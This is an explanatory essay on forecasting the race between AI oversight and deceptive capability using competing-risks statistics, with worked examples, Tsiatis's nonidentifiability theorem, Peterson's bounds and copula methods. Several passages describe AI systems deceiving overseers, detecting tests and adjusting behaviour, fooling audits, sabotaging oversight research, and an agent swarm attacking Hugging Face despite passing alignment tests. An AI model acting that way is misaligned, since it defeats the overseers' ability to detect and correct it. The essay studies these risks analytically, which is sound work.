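# Forecasting Races Between Alignment Progress and Dangerous Capabilities

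## What is being forecast in a race between oversight and deceptive capability?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to notice and correct them when they don't. Much of that work concerns oversight, which includes testing systems before release, monitoring them in use, and building tools to interpret what happens inside a model. Meanwhile, AI systems are becoming more capable, and a capable enough system could mislead the people who check it. Forecasters and AI companies therefore ask whether adequate oversight methods will arrive before AI systems can reliably deceive their overseers.

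People ask this now because companies have begun to use AI to build and check AI. AI systems do a growing share of the work on their own successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, tries to estimate how much this speeds up the company's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research nonprofit, gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). The testimony compares the humans in that future to a board of directors at the top of a company of AIs, relying on AI-written explanations of what the company is doing.

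The order of the two events matters because of a feedback loop, which the research group EleutherAI describes in the introduction to its mathematical model of the problem. Overseers need AI help to keep up with AI, but they can trust that help only while they can catch and fix any tendency it has to act against them. If they fall behind, they lose the tools they need to catch up. A mistake found after adequate oversight exists will probably be fixed, but if deception is going undetected, the same mistake could pass into the next generation of systems.

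Some people inside the companies expect deception to succeed eventually. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) quotes one researcher who told Axios that if models become smarter than humans, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". To be a forecast, the remark would need a date and a test.

### The two events

Adequate oversight can be dated to when methods for detecting and correcting AI misbehaviour pass a stated test of sufficiency. Deceptive capability can be dated to when an AI system becomes able, by a stated test, to reliably mislead its overseers, whether or not it ever does.

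The forecast depends heavily on the tests used to define oversight and deceptive capability. A test for oversight might require auditors to find nineteen out of twenty flaws that a separate team has planted in a set of models. Anthropic has run a small exercise of this kind, and several of the auditing teams found the planted flaw. A test for deceptive capability might require a model instructed to sabotage a task to get past a fixed set of monitors nine times in ten. The monitors have to stay fixed because, if they improved along with everything else, adequate oversight would rule out deceptive capability by definition and there would be no race to forecast.

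In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He also warned that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. These timelines don't quite amount to a forecast that oversight will lose, because the essay gives no probability for which milestone comes first. "As soon as" marks the early end of a range, and the essay also sets a company goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The milestones also differ from the two events defined above, since interpretability is one part of oversight and a country of geniuses is a level of general ability.

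Amodei also qualified the race metaphor, saying the matter is not "all-or-nothing" because every advance in interpretability helps somewhat. EleutherAI's model likewise contains no single moment at which humans keep or lose control. The underlying progress is indeed gradual, so a forecast can give a date only if someone chooses a threshold, much as doctors date the onset of diabetes from a blood-sugar reading. A stricter threshold gives a later date.

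### Ten imaginary races

The example below uses ten hypothetical worlds that start from the present and then diverge. In each world, both events have a latent arrival time, which is when the event would happen if the other did not come first and prevent or change it. The numbers are invented and count years from now.

| Race | Oversight: latent time | Deceptive capability: latent time | Observed first event | Hidden second time |
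|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Oversight, year 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Oversight, year 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Oversight, year 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Oversight, year 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Oversight, year 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | Oversight, year 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | Deceptive capability, year 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | Deceptive capability, year 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 5 | Deceptive capability, year 5 | 12 |
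| 10 | 16 | 6 | Deceptive capability, year 6 | 16 |

In race 8, deceptive capability arrives in year 2 and oversight was due in year 10, but observers in that race never learn the second date. After year 2, oversight research continues under different conditions, perhaps with deceptive systems helping to do it, so observers know only that the latent time for oversight is after year 2. Statisticians call an arrival time censored when it is known only to fall within some range. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (2026), distinguish three forms of censoring. In right censoring the event had not happened when observation stopped, in left censoring it happened before observation began, and in interval censoring it happened between two observations. If an annual audit finds deceptive capability in year 5 but not in year 4, the arrival time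 is interval-censored.

The hazard of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In a race, the hazard is calculated only over cases where neither event has happened. Six races (4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10) are still open at the start of year 4. Oversight comes first in one of them that year and deceptive capability comes first in another, so each has a hazard of one in six. Cumulative incidence is the chance that a given event has happened, and happened first, by a given date. By the end of year 4, it is four in ten for oversight and two in ten for deceptive capability, with four races undecided.

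Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, suggest picturing hazards as momentary forces. The sum of the two forces determines when a race ends, and their relative size at that moment determines which event ends it. In year 3 of the example, oversight wins both of the races that end. In year 4 the forces are equal, so each event is equally likely to end a race.

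### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks about "the race" may want to know which event comes first. In the table, oversight comes first in six races out of ten. This fraction is the order probability, and headlines and bets are usually about something like it.

The order probability doesn't measure the size of the lead. Oversight wins six races by an average of 16 months and loses the other four by an average of seven and a half years, so over all ten it arrives an average of 2.2 years later than deceptive capability. The margins also determine the effect of a change of pace. A policy that delayed deceptive capability by two years without affecting oversight research would reverse none of the four losses, because even the narrowest was by more than five years. Bringing deceptive capability forward by 18 months would turn four of oversight's six wins into losses. Amodei argued that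 a lead of one or two years, spent on interpretability, could make the difference between having a working diagnostic tool and having none. He may be right, but that depends on the losses being narrow, and an order probability of 60% is compatible with either narrow or huge losses.

A policymaker may care instead about when oversight would arrive if somebody held deceptive capability back. This is the stand-alone timeline for oversight, the probability distribution of its arrival time taken by itself. Here it has an average of seven years, and oversight is ready by year 10 in eight races. Actual observers would think oversight arrives much sooner, because they see it arrive only in the races it wins, after an average of 3.8 years. The slow cases are missing from their records because they were slow. Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006) explains that collecting more such records does not in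 general fix this unless the analyst adds assumptions that the records cannot test.

Some statisticians object to latent times because a time nobody can observe is hypothetical. Allignol and colleagues relay this complaint and mention a debate over whether a patient who has died of a heart attack may "conceptually" still die of something else. Their remedy is to work with hazards alone. That is enough to forecast the order of events, but not to answer the held-back question, which is hypothetical by nature. Still, the complaint shows how vague that question often is. A halt to all training of advanced models would deprive oversight researchers of the models they need to study, while a rule that kept such models inside the laboratory would not. The answer differs between these cases, so a forecaster has to say who holds deceptive capability back and how.

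Finally, there is the exposure period, the time during which deceptive capability exists without adequate oversight. If deceptive systems don't affect oversight research, the average exposure equals the average gap in the table's lost races, seven and a half years. If they slow the remaining work to half its pace, the average becomes fifteen years. If an early scandal prompts a doubling of the pace, it drops to under four. If the systems sabotage the work permanently, the exposure never ends. The order probability is 60% in all of these cases. The two-year delay that turned no losses into wins would still shorten every exposure period by two years at the original pace of research, a benefit that a forecaster who looked only at the order would miss.

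Exposure can also begin after oversight has pulled ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends a "safety range", the levels of capability that developers can handle safely, while general AI research pushes out a "capability frontier". In this model, the frontier can still overtake the range later, so a test that oversight passed against one generation of models may mean little for the next.

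### Where the method comes from

The analysis of competing risks dates from April 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli began reading *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. Sally Blower reissued the paper with a commentary in 2004. Bernoulli wanted to know how many more people would live if inoculation removed smallpox as a cause of death. He had no data on a population without smallpox, so he started from an existing life table and assumed that each year smallpox attacked one in eight of the people who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it attacked. Of 1,300 newborns, 565 reached the age of 25 with smallpox present, and he calculated that 644 would reach it without smallpox.

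Bernoulli's tables also show why the held-back question needs its own calculation. By age 24, smallpox has killed about 98 of the 1,300, but removing it leaves only about 80 more alive, because other diseases would have killed the other 18 or so.

The calculation assumes that people saved by inoculation die of other causes at the ordinary rate. Critics at the time doubted this, because eliminating one cause might change the risk from the others. Seal (1977), in *Multiple decrements or competing risks*, describes the same doubt in a later dispute among German actuaries over disability and death. Seal credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with naming the problem "competing risks" in 1950.

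Modern medicine has the data that Bernoulli lacked, and the distinction still changes the estimates. Sørensen and colleagues followed 156,245 Danish patients after a first blood clot in a vein and estimated their ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. The estimate was 30.7% when they treated patients who died of other causes as lost to follow-up, and 23.5% when they counted those deaths as competing events.

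Sørensen and colleagues define competing risks as events where one prevents the others. That is too strict for AI, because oversight research might well continue after deceptive capability arrives. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk*, a study of HIV patients, uses a looser definition that fits better, in which the first event may either prevent the others or change their probability. For example, tuberculosis hastens the onset of AIDS. Lindqvist describes an even closer case from engineering. A maintenance crew replaces a machine part before it fails, so nobody can find out when it would have failed. The crew decides when to replace the part by watching it, so the replacement time and the failure time are unlikely to be independent.

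### Where AI departs from it

Denmark had 156,245 patients, but there is only one history of AI, so nobody can estimate a hazard by counting how many undecided worlds settled this year. "Six in ten" is a count in the table, but for the actual race it can only be a degree of belief, like those forecasters post on sites such as Metaculus, and a single outcome will barely test it.

The other difference is that neither event is easy to observe. Lindqvist's set-up assumes that an observer can record when a failure happened and assign it to exactly one type, which is reasonable for a snapped wire. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.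 Amodei compared judging a model's honesty by its outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can teach you something, but not reliably.

Forecasting when oversight will be adequate is no easier. Kokotajlo told the senators about a swarm of roughly a thousand AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had apparently gone through some alignment training, and their scores on alignment tests had looked reasonable.

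The two blind spots compound each other, because a system that can fool the test for deception may also make the overseers' methods appear to work. In race 8, for example, deceptive capability arrives in year 2 and nobody notices. In year 4 the auditors test the oversight methods, the models behave well, and the methods pass. The observers record that oversight won in year 4, although deceptive capability had won two years earlier.

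## What does a record of past races reveal, and what does it leave hidden?

Suppose that neither blind spot existed and that there were many histories of AI instead of one. Observers followed 100 comparable races from the same starting point to a fixed date and correctly recorded which event came first in each race, and when. Oversight came first in 30 races and deceptive capability in 50. In the other 20, neither had happened by the fixed date.

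The numbers are invented, and nobody will ever have such a record. But it is about the best data a forecaster could have, so a forecaster who can't answer a question from this record won't be able to answer it by watching the one real race.

### What counting can settle

By the fixed date, the cumulative incidence is 30% for oversight and 50% for deceptive capability. Observers get both figures by counting observed events, without assuming anything about whether late oversight tends to go with late or early deceptive capability.

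Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. With a hundred races, the 30% could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction, but with 10,000 races that margin shrinks to about one point. Unlimited data would also determine the cumulative incidence at every earlier date and each event's hazard among the races still undecided. *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* calls these two the "basic identifiable quantities" of competing-risks data.

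The record shows which event came first during the period observed, but oversight's final share of wins depends on the 20 undecided races. That share will be 30% if oversight wins none of them and 50% if it wins them all. Oversight won 30 of the 80 decided races, or 37.5%, but using that figure as its final share assumes the undecided races will split the same way. They may not, since whatever kept them undecided could favour one side.

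Even an identified figure is easy to misread. Oversight can only win races that are still open, so its cumulative incidence depends on both hazards. Suppose the two hazards keep a constant ratio of three to five, which matches the 30 and the 50. If the hazard of deceptive capability doubled and the hazard of oversight stayed the same, oversight would win about 21 races instead of 30. Someone comparing the totals in the two records might wrongly conclude that oversight research had slowed down.

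The record is much less useful for the other three questions. The size of the lead depends on both arrival times, and observers have at most one per race. The exposure period begins in the 50 races that deceptive capability won, but the record stops before it ends. Observers could fix that by continuing to watch those races. Germán Rodríguez's lecture notes *Competing Risks* (2005) give a comparable case: when people drop out of a long-running survey, researchers can sometimes still find out when they died. Continuing to watch an AI race would measure the actual exposure, but it would not recover oversight's latent time, because deceptive systems may have sped up or slowed down the work on oversight in the meantime.

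A record of past races does not reveal the stand-alone timeline for oversight. The latent time is censored in every race that oversight did not win, and the pattern across many races contains no clue to it, even when all the dates are known exactly.

### The theorem of Cox and Tsiatis

For any pair of latent times that depend on each other, an independent pair produces exactly the same record, with the same cumulative incidence for each event at every date. David Cox pointed this out for two competing events in 1959, according to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012). Tsiatis proved it for any number of events in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975).

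A chart shows why this is possible. Each race is a point, with oversight's latent time on the horizontal axis and deceptive capability's on the vertical axis, and ties fall on the diagonal. If oversight wins a race in year 3, observers know that the point is directly above the 3 on the horizontal axis and above the diagonal, but not how far above. The point could be moved higher without changing the record.

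Tsiatis's first theorem expresses this in calculus. The joint survival function gives the chance that oversight arrives later than time s and deceptive capability later than time t. The rate at which oversight wins races at a given time equals the downward slope of that function in the s direction, at the point where s and t both equal that time. The record therefore depends on the function only through its slopes at points where s equals t.

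The second theorem shows how to construct the independent pair from the record alone. At each moment, the rate at which races are ending with oversight first, divided by the share of races still undecided, is oversight's hazard within the race, or its cause-specific hazard. In year 4 of the ten imaginary races, this was one in six. The same calculation gives deceptive capability's hazard.

Next, we can treat each hazard as if its event had no competitor. If an event has hazard r(u) at each time u, the probability that it has not happened by time t is exp(−R(t)), where R(t) is the integral of r(u) from zero to t. Each hazard therefore gives a separate timeline for its event, up to the end of the record.

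The last step is to independently draw an oversight time from one timeline and a deceptive-capability time from the other, with the earlier one winning the race. Because the draws are independent, knowing that deceptive capability has not arrived yet gives no information about when oversight will arrive. Oversight's hazard among undecided races therefore equals its stand-alone hazard, which was taken from the record. The same holds for deceptive capability. The two hazards together determine everything in the record, so these made-up independent races reproduce it exactly. Lindqvist adds that only one independent model does so.

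When we apply the construction to the 100 races, again assuming the hazards stay in a constant ratio, we get a 45% chance that oversight arrives by the date if somebody holds back deceptive capability. This figure depends on the assumption of independence as well as the record. The record alone only limits the true figure to a wide range.

### How wrong the independent answer can be

Tsiatis illustrated the theorem with a formula that the statistician Emil Gumbel had introduced in 1960, choosing it for simplicity and not for realism. The original example concerned two causes of death. Here the times are those of oversight (s) and deceptive capability (t), in years, and the joint survival function is

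exp(−λs − μt − θst), with λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and θ = 0.02.

Setting t to zero leaves oversight's true stand-alone survival, exp(−λs), so oversight alone has a constant hazard of 0.1 a year. The parameter θ sets how the two times depend on each other. They are independent if θ is zero, but if it is positive, long waits for one event tend to go with short waits for the other.

Among races still undecided at time t, the hazard of oversight is λ + θt, so observers would see it rise from 0.1 at the start to 0.3 by year 10. It rises because the races still open at year 10 are those in which deceptive capability is slow, and under this formula those are also the races in which oversight is quick. Observers would probably conclude, mistakenly, that oversight research was speeding up.

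An analyst who assumes independence treats the rising hazard as the true one. Integrating it from 0 to t gives λt + θt²/2, so the computed survival is exp(−λt − θt²/2). At year 10, the true survival is exp(−1), or 0.37, but the computed survival is exp(−2), or 0.14.

| Year | Races still undecided | Oversight not yet due: true stand-alone figure | Same figure computed under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
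| 2 | 51% | 82% | 79% |
| 5 | 14% | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 37% | 14% |

The error is small while most races are open and grows as they close. If deceptive capability were held back, the analyst would estimate a median of 4.7 years until oversight arrives, but the correct median is 6.9 years. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, and data from more races would only increase the analyst's confidence in the 4.7-year estimate.

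Tsiatis also plotted the example with θ = 0.1, which doesn't give a valid probability distribution. In *The Maximum Likelihood Degree of Gumbel's Type-I Bivariate Exponential Distribution*, Yadav and Srivastava (2025) restrict θ to between 0 and 1 when both rates equal one. For other rates, rescaling time changes the upper limit to λμ, which is 0.02 here. The case in the table is valid because its θ equals this limit, but 0.1 is five times the limit. With θ = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about minus 5% that both events are due within the first year. The error affects one of the plotted illustrations but not the theorem, whose proof doesn't rely on the example.

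### Why a good fit cannot confirm independence

Before 1975, researchers commonly assumed that the times were independent, fitted a model, and checked whether it reproduced the observed deaths. Tsiatis remarks that such studies often ended with "expressions of satisfaction" that it did. But every possible record can be reproduced by some independent model, even if the times were strongly dependent, so the check can't fail and passing it is no evidence of independence.

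A more tempting mistake is to fit a formula that includes dependence and let the data estimate how much there is. With Gumbel's formula, a long enough record would give an estimate of 0.02 for θ with a small margin of error. But an analyst who assumed independent times with steadily rising hazards would fit the same record equally well and get the same 0.02. In that model, the number is the yearly increase in each hazard and doesn't measure dependence. Rodríguez works through another formula with the same defect and explains that the likelihood (the probability a model gives to the data) depends only on the cause-specific hazards. The record can't be used to estimate anything that those hazards don't determine.

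A record could rule out Gumbel's formula, which requires both hazards to rise linearly at the same rate. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (Akhmedov, 2026) distinguishes between assumptions that identify a quantity and assumptions that are refutable. An assumption identifies a quantity if it leaves only one possible value for it, and it is refutable if some possible data would contradict it. Neither property implies the other. Independence identifies the stand-alone timelines, but no record of first events can refute it, so it gives a definite answer even when it is false. Akhmedov shows that some other identifying assumptions become refutable when the races differ in known ways, but a plain list of winners and dates doesn't record those differences.

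Being sure that the times are dependent doesn't help much either. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) cites a 2014 proof by Wang that two dependent models with different strengths of dependence and different stand-alone timelines can also produce identical records. A forecaster who rejects independence still has to say how strong the dependence is, and can't determine that from the record.

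Even together with the record, both stand-alone timelines would not determine the joint distribution. Martin Crowder showed this in 1991 and spoke of an "identifiability crisis", as Schwarz and colleagues recount. In the ten imaginary races, deceptive capability won four, in years 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the hidden oversight times were 10, 9, 12 and 16 respectively. If we reassign those hidden times as 16, 12, 10 and 9, the record stays the same, and so do both stand-alone timelines, because the same ten oversight times are still there. But the earliest deception is now paired with the latest oversight, and the longest gap grows from ten years to fourteen.

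### What a Bayesian forecaster gains

Bayesian forecasters start with a prior, their degrees of belief before seeing the data, and shift belief towards the hypotheses that predicted the data best. Statisticians disagree about whether this overcomes unidentifiability, where the data cannot distinguish between some hypotheses. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", but *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) argues against this.

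Lindley had a point, because a prior on the dependence does yield an answer. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two fully specified hypotheses about Tsiatis's example, Gumbel's formula and the independent model that matches it. The chance that oversight is still not due at year 10 is 37% under Gumbel's formula and 14% under independence, so the forecaster says 25%. That estimate is usable, and reporting it is more honest than reporting 14%, because it includes the doubt about dependence. Lindqvist defends this sort of reasoning on practical grounds. An engineer who knows that a maintenance crew watches the machines would be foolish to ignore this just because the failure records can't prove it matters.

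However, the two hypotheses predict the same record, so no record can change the odds between them. A second forecaster who is 90% sure of independence will say 16%, and after a million races the first will still say 25% and the second 16%. Usually, the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of the field, explains. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls the exception the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch": a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) always makes an analysis possible, but the data will be uninformative about some quantities.

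This is hard to notice because a forecaster's belief about dependence can change anyway. San Martín and González use a small example with three hypotheses, two of which make identical predictions, that easily applies to races. Under hypothesis A, oversight wins half of all decided races. Under B and C it wins a third, with independent times in B and dependent times in C. A forecaster starts with 40% on A, 40% on B and 20% on C, then counts the winners in the 80 decided races of the running example. Oversight won 30 of them, which is closer to a third than to a half. The forecaster's belief in A therefore drops to 7%, while belief in B rises to 62% and belief in C to 31%.

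The forecaster now believes in independence much more than before, but B gained probability only because A lost it. The forecaster could easily report this gain as a finding, even though B is still exactly twice as likely as C, as it was at the start. *The Bayesian Way* describes this formally with Philip Dawid's 1979 definition, under which a parameter is nonidentifiable if, once the other parameters are known, the data add nothing to what the prior already implied about it. The data can still shift beliefs about that parameter indirectly, through the prior's links between it and the other parameters.

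San Martín and González argue that concentrating the prior on one value, however tightly, doesn't fix the problem. A prior identifies the parameter only if it gives the alternatives zero probability, which they call a dogmatic constraint. Assuming independence outright is one such constraint.

Neath and Samaniego (1996), in *On bayesian estimation of the multiple decrement function in the competing risks problem*, found that updating can make the estimate of a nonidentifiable quantity worse, even with unlimited data. Tsiatis's example shows how. Suppose a forecaster is certain of independence and initially expects oversight to have a constant hazard of 0.1. The forecaster's first estimate for year 10 is then 37%, which happens to be correct. As the races come in, the observed hazard turns out to be rising, and the forecaster lowers the estimate to 14%. The revision improves predictions of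 who wins the next race but makes the answer to the held-back question badly wrong.

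## How much can be said without knowing how the two times depend on each other?

By Tsiatis's theorem, the record of the 100 races can't determine exactly how many times oversight would have arrived by the fixed date if deceptive capability had been held back in every race, but it does limit the possible answers. Oversight won 30 of the races, deceptive capability won 50, and 20 were undecided at that date. Without any assumption about dependence, the number is therefore at least 30 and at most 80.

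### Peterson's bounds

The statistician A. V. Peterson published the general form of this argument in 1976. Oversight arrived by the date in the 30 races it won, so those races count. The 20 undecided races don't count, because oversight's latent time must lie after the date. Otherwise it would have arrived and ended the race. In the 50 races that deceptive capability won, oversight may have been a day or thirty years behind, so anywhere from none to all of them could count.

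In symbols, let O be the latent time of oversight, D the latent time of deceptive capability, and t the fixed date. Then

P(O ≤ t and O < D) ≤ P(O ≤ t) ≤ P(O ≤ t or D ≤ t).

These bounds put oversight's own chance of arriving by the date between 30% and 80%. The width of this range is the share of races that deceptive capability won, and undecided races add nothing to it. The same argument puts deceptive capability's own chance of arriving by the date between 50% and 80%, a narrower range because oversight came first in only 30 races. The more often oversight loses, the less observers can learn about when it would have arrived.

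Observing more races would not narrow the range between 30% and 80%. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) states that Peterson's bounds are the best obtainable from the observed data alone. The figure would be 80% only if oversight had been due by the date in every race it lost, and 30% only if it had been due by then in none of them. Most people would find both extremes hard to believe, but that is a judgement about how AI development works and can't be drawn from the record of races.

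Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. A government willing to hold back deceptive capability for a one-in-four chance of adequate oversight by the date can do so without knowing how the two times depend on each other. If it wanted even odds, it would need to know more about the dependence before deciding.

The bounds also restrict a whole timeline more tightly than they restrict any single date. Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, build on an observation by Crowder that the gap between the true timeline and its lower bound can never shrink. Suppose the hazards in the 100 races are constant. Halfway to the date, oversight has won 21 races and 55 have ended, so Peterson's range is 21% to 55%. A forecaster cannot then give oversight alone a 55% chance of arriving by halfway and a 60% chance by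 the date, even though each figure is inside its range. A 55% chance by halfway requires that oversight was due by then in about 34 of the races it had already lost. Adding those 34 to the 30 races oversight has won by the date makes the second figure at least 64%.

### Comparing lost races with open ones

To narrow the range, a forecaster has to assume something about the 50 lost races. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, do this with one number, ρ. At any moment, some of the races in which oversight is not yet due are still open, and the rest have been lost to deceptive capability. ρ is oversight's hazard in the lost races divided by its hazard in the open ones. If ρ is 2, oversight is twice as likely to fall due this month in a lost race as in an open one. If ρ is 1 at all times, the answer is the same as under independence. Early deceptive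 capability tends to go with early oversight if ρ is above 1, and with late oversight if ρ is below 1.

The calculation is short if the hazards are constant. Let the whole period up to the date be one unit of time. Since 20% of races are still undecided at the end, the two hazards must add up to −ln(0.2), or 1.609. Splitting that three to five, like the wins, gives 0.604 for oversight and 1.006 for deceptive capability. The chance that oversight is not due by the date is then

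0.2 + ∫₀¹ 1.006 exp(−1.609s) exp(−0.604ρ(1 − s)) ds.

The 0.2 is the share of races left undecided. Inside the integral, 1.006 exp(−1.609s) is the rate at which deceptive capability wins races at time s. The last factor is the chance that oversight, whose hazard after such a win is 0.604ρ, does not arrive in the time that remains.

| ρ | Lost races in which oversight was due by the date (of 50) | Oversight due by the date (of 100) |
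|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 39.2 | 69.2 |
| no upper limit | 50 | 80 |

The first and last rows are Peterson's bounds. A forecaster willing to say that ρ lies between 0.5 and 2 can narrow the range of 30–80% to about 38–55%.

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men with advanced prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes, 113 from heart attacks and 54 from strokes or clots in the lung. They estimated the proportion who would have gone at least 51 months without a fatal heart attack if the other two causes had not killed anyone. (This is the chance that the event has not arrived, whereas the figures for oversight give the chance that it has.) Peterson's bounds were 0.174 and 0.431. With ρ between a half and two, the bounds were 0.257 and 0.358, a range less than half as wide. Assuming independence, the estimate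 was 0.310.

They also argue that assuming independence is often good enough. When they allowed for eight recorded characteristics of the patients, such as age and blood pressure, their estimates changed by no more than 0.006. In invented populations, they found large errors only when the competing event was common and the two hazards were strongly related. One such population had five equal groups, with hazards of 1 to 5 for the event of interest and 2 to 10 for its competitor. When 20% of people had truly not yet had the event, the calculation that assumed independence put this share at 31% if the two hazards rose together across the groups, and 9% if one rose as the other fell. An AI race could easily be such a case, because deceptive capability wins half of the 100 races, and the same computing power and research talent may drive both events.

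The held-back question is about worlds where deceptive systems never arrive, so ρ expresses only what an early deceptive capability indicates about how quickly oversight was coming anyway. Deceptive systems might sabotage oversight research, but that is no reason to lower ρ here, because the sabotage wouldn't happen in those worlds. If the forecaster does include the real effect of deceptive systems on the research, the formula gives a different useful quantity, the chance that oversight actually arrives by the date, whether before or after deceptive systems do.

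### Assuming a concordance or a copula

In 1988, Klein and Moeschberger instead asked the user for a range of concordance. Two races picked at random are concordant if the one with the later oversight time also has the later deceptive-capability time, and discordant if the order is reversed. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of concordance, is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. It is zero under independence and 1/3 if two pairs in three are concordant.

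Concordance alone doesn't determine the answer, because many patterns of dependence have the same τ. A copula specifies the full pattern and combines the two separate timelines into one joint distribution. According to Schwarz and colleagues, Klein and Moeschberger used the Clayton copula, a standard family with one adjustable parameter.

For the member of that family with a τ of 1/3, the odds that at least one of the two events has arrived by a given date equal the odds for oversight plus the odds for deceptive capability. In the 100 races, 80 have ended and 20 have not, so the combined odds are 4. With hazards in a constant ratio of three to five, the odds are 1.5 for oversight and 2.5 for deceptive capability, which gives a 60% chance that oversight would have arrived by that date. With a τ of −1/3, the chance is 37%. A forecaster who accepts the Clayton pattern and any τ between −1/3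 and 1/3 therefore gets a range of 37% to 60%.

Zheng and Klein (1996) generalise this in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*. They show that if the copula is known, whatever its family, the record is enough to identify the stand-alone timelines, and they construct an estimator for them. The calculation that assumes independence is a special case of this result.

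These methods require different knowledge. Slud and Rubinstein's requires a limit on how much lost races differ from open ones. Klein and Moeschberger's requires a family of copulas and a rough idea of how often a late time for one event goes with a late time for the other. Zheng and Klein's requires the exact copula, which hardly anyone could claim to know for AI. According to *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, an error in the degree of dependence can bias Zheng and Klein's estimator badly. In the 100 races, assuming independence when τ is really 1/3 gives 45% instead of 60%. The choice of family matters less here, since switching to the Gumbel–Hougaard copula with the same τ gives 57%.

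Some statisticians would prefer to estimate the dependence. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) points out that Tsiatis's proof assumed nothing about the shape of the stand-alone timelines. If the analyst knows the shape, the record may contain more information than the theorem suggests. *A single risk approach* proves that the record does contain more for several common shapes and a class of copulas that includes Clayton's.

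The 100 races show how much the copula family contributes to such a result. Suppose the hazards in the record are constant, and the forecaster assumes that oversight on its own would have a constant hazard. Within the Clayton family, only independence fits both the record and this assumption, so the answer is 45%. Within the Gumbel–Hougaard family, every positive degree of dependence fits, and the answer could be anything from 45% to 80%. (*A single risk approach* excludes this family by a technical condition.) Dropping the copula altogether also leaves 45% to 80%, since Bedford and Meilijson show that the constant hazards compatible with a record always form an interval. So assuming a constant hazard rules out answers below 45%, but the single figure comes from choosing Clayton.

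### The war on cancer

Economists faced a version of this problem when they judged cancer research while a competing risk was changing. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971 and greatly increased federal research funding. The age-adjusted cancer death rate was 198.7 per 100,000 Americans in 1973 and 198.6 in 2000, and many people called the war a failure.

Deaths from cardiovascular disease had meanwhile fallen dramatically, which left more people alive to die of cancer, and the mix of people at risk may have changed too. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, asked whether this had hidden progress against cancer. They did not want to assume that the two causes of death were independent, because smoking and obesity raise the risk of both diseases.

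They combined census counts with death certificates for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, separately for black and white men and women over 45, and stopped following people at age 80. White men alone provided about 40 million observations in each of 1970 and 2000, so sampling error was tiny. Peterson's bounds for those two years were still so wide that nobody could tell whether survival from cancer had gone up or down.

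They then assumed that, between 1970 and a later year, the latent time until death from cancer was multiplied by one factor and the latent time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. The two times could depend on each other in any way, as long as their joint distribution was the same in both years apart from this scaling. They also assumed that other causes of death were independent of these two. For each pair of factors, a computer searched for a joint distribution that would reproduce the deaths in both years, and the pairs that came closest formed the estimated range.

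The 2004 draft of Honoré and Lleras-Muney's study estimated that the time until death from cancer rose by 13% to 15% for white men between 1970 and 2000 when it allowed for dependence, and by 6% when it assumed independence. For white women, the estimates were about 20% and 9%. For lung cancer in white men, the estimated time until death rose by 18% when the study allowed for dependence, but fell by 3% when it assumed independence.

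Most of this precision came from the stretching assumption. In the *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"* (2006), Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept the assumption for cancer but dropped it for cardiovascular disease. The factor for white men could then be anything from 0.65 to 2.12, so the time until death from cancer might have shrunk by about a third, more than doubled, or changed by any amount in between. Only one of the twelve ranges they computed this way excluded the possibility of no change.

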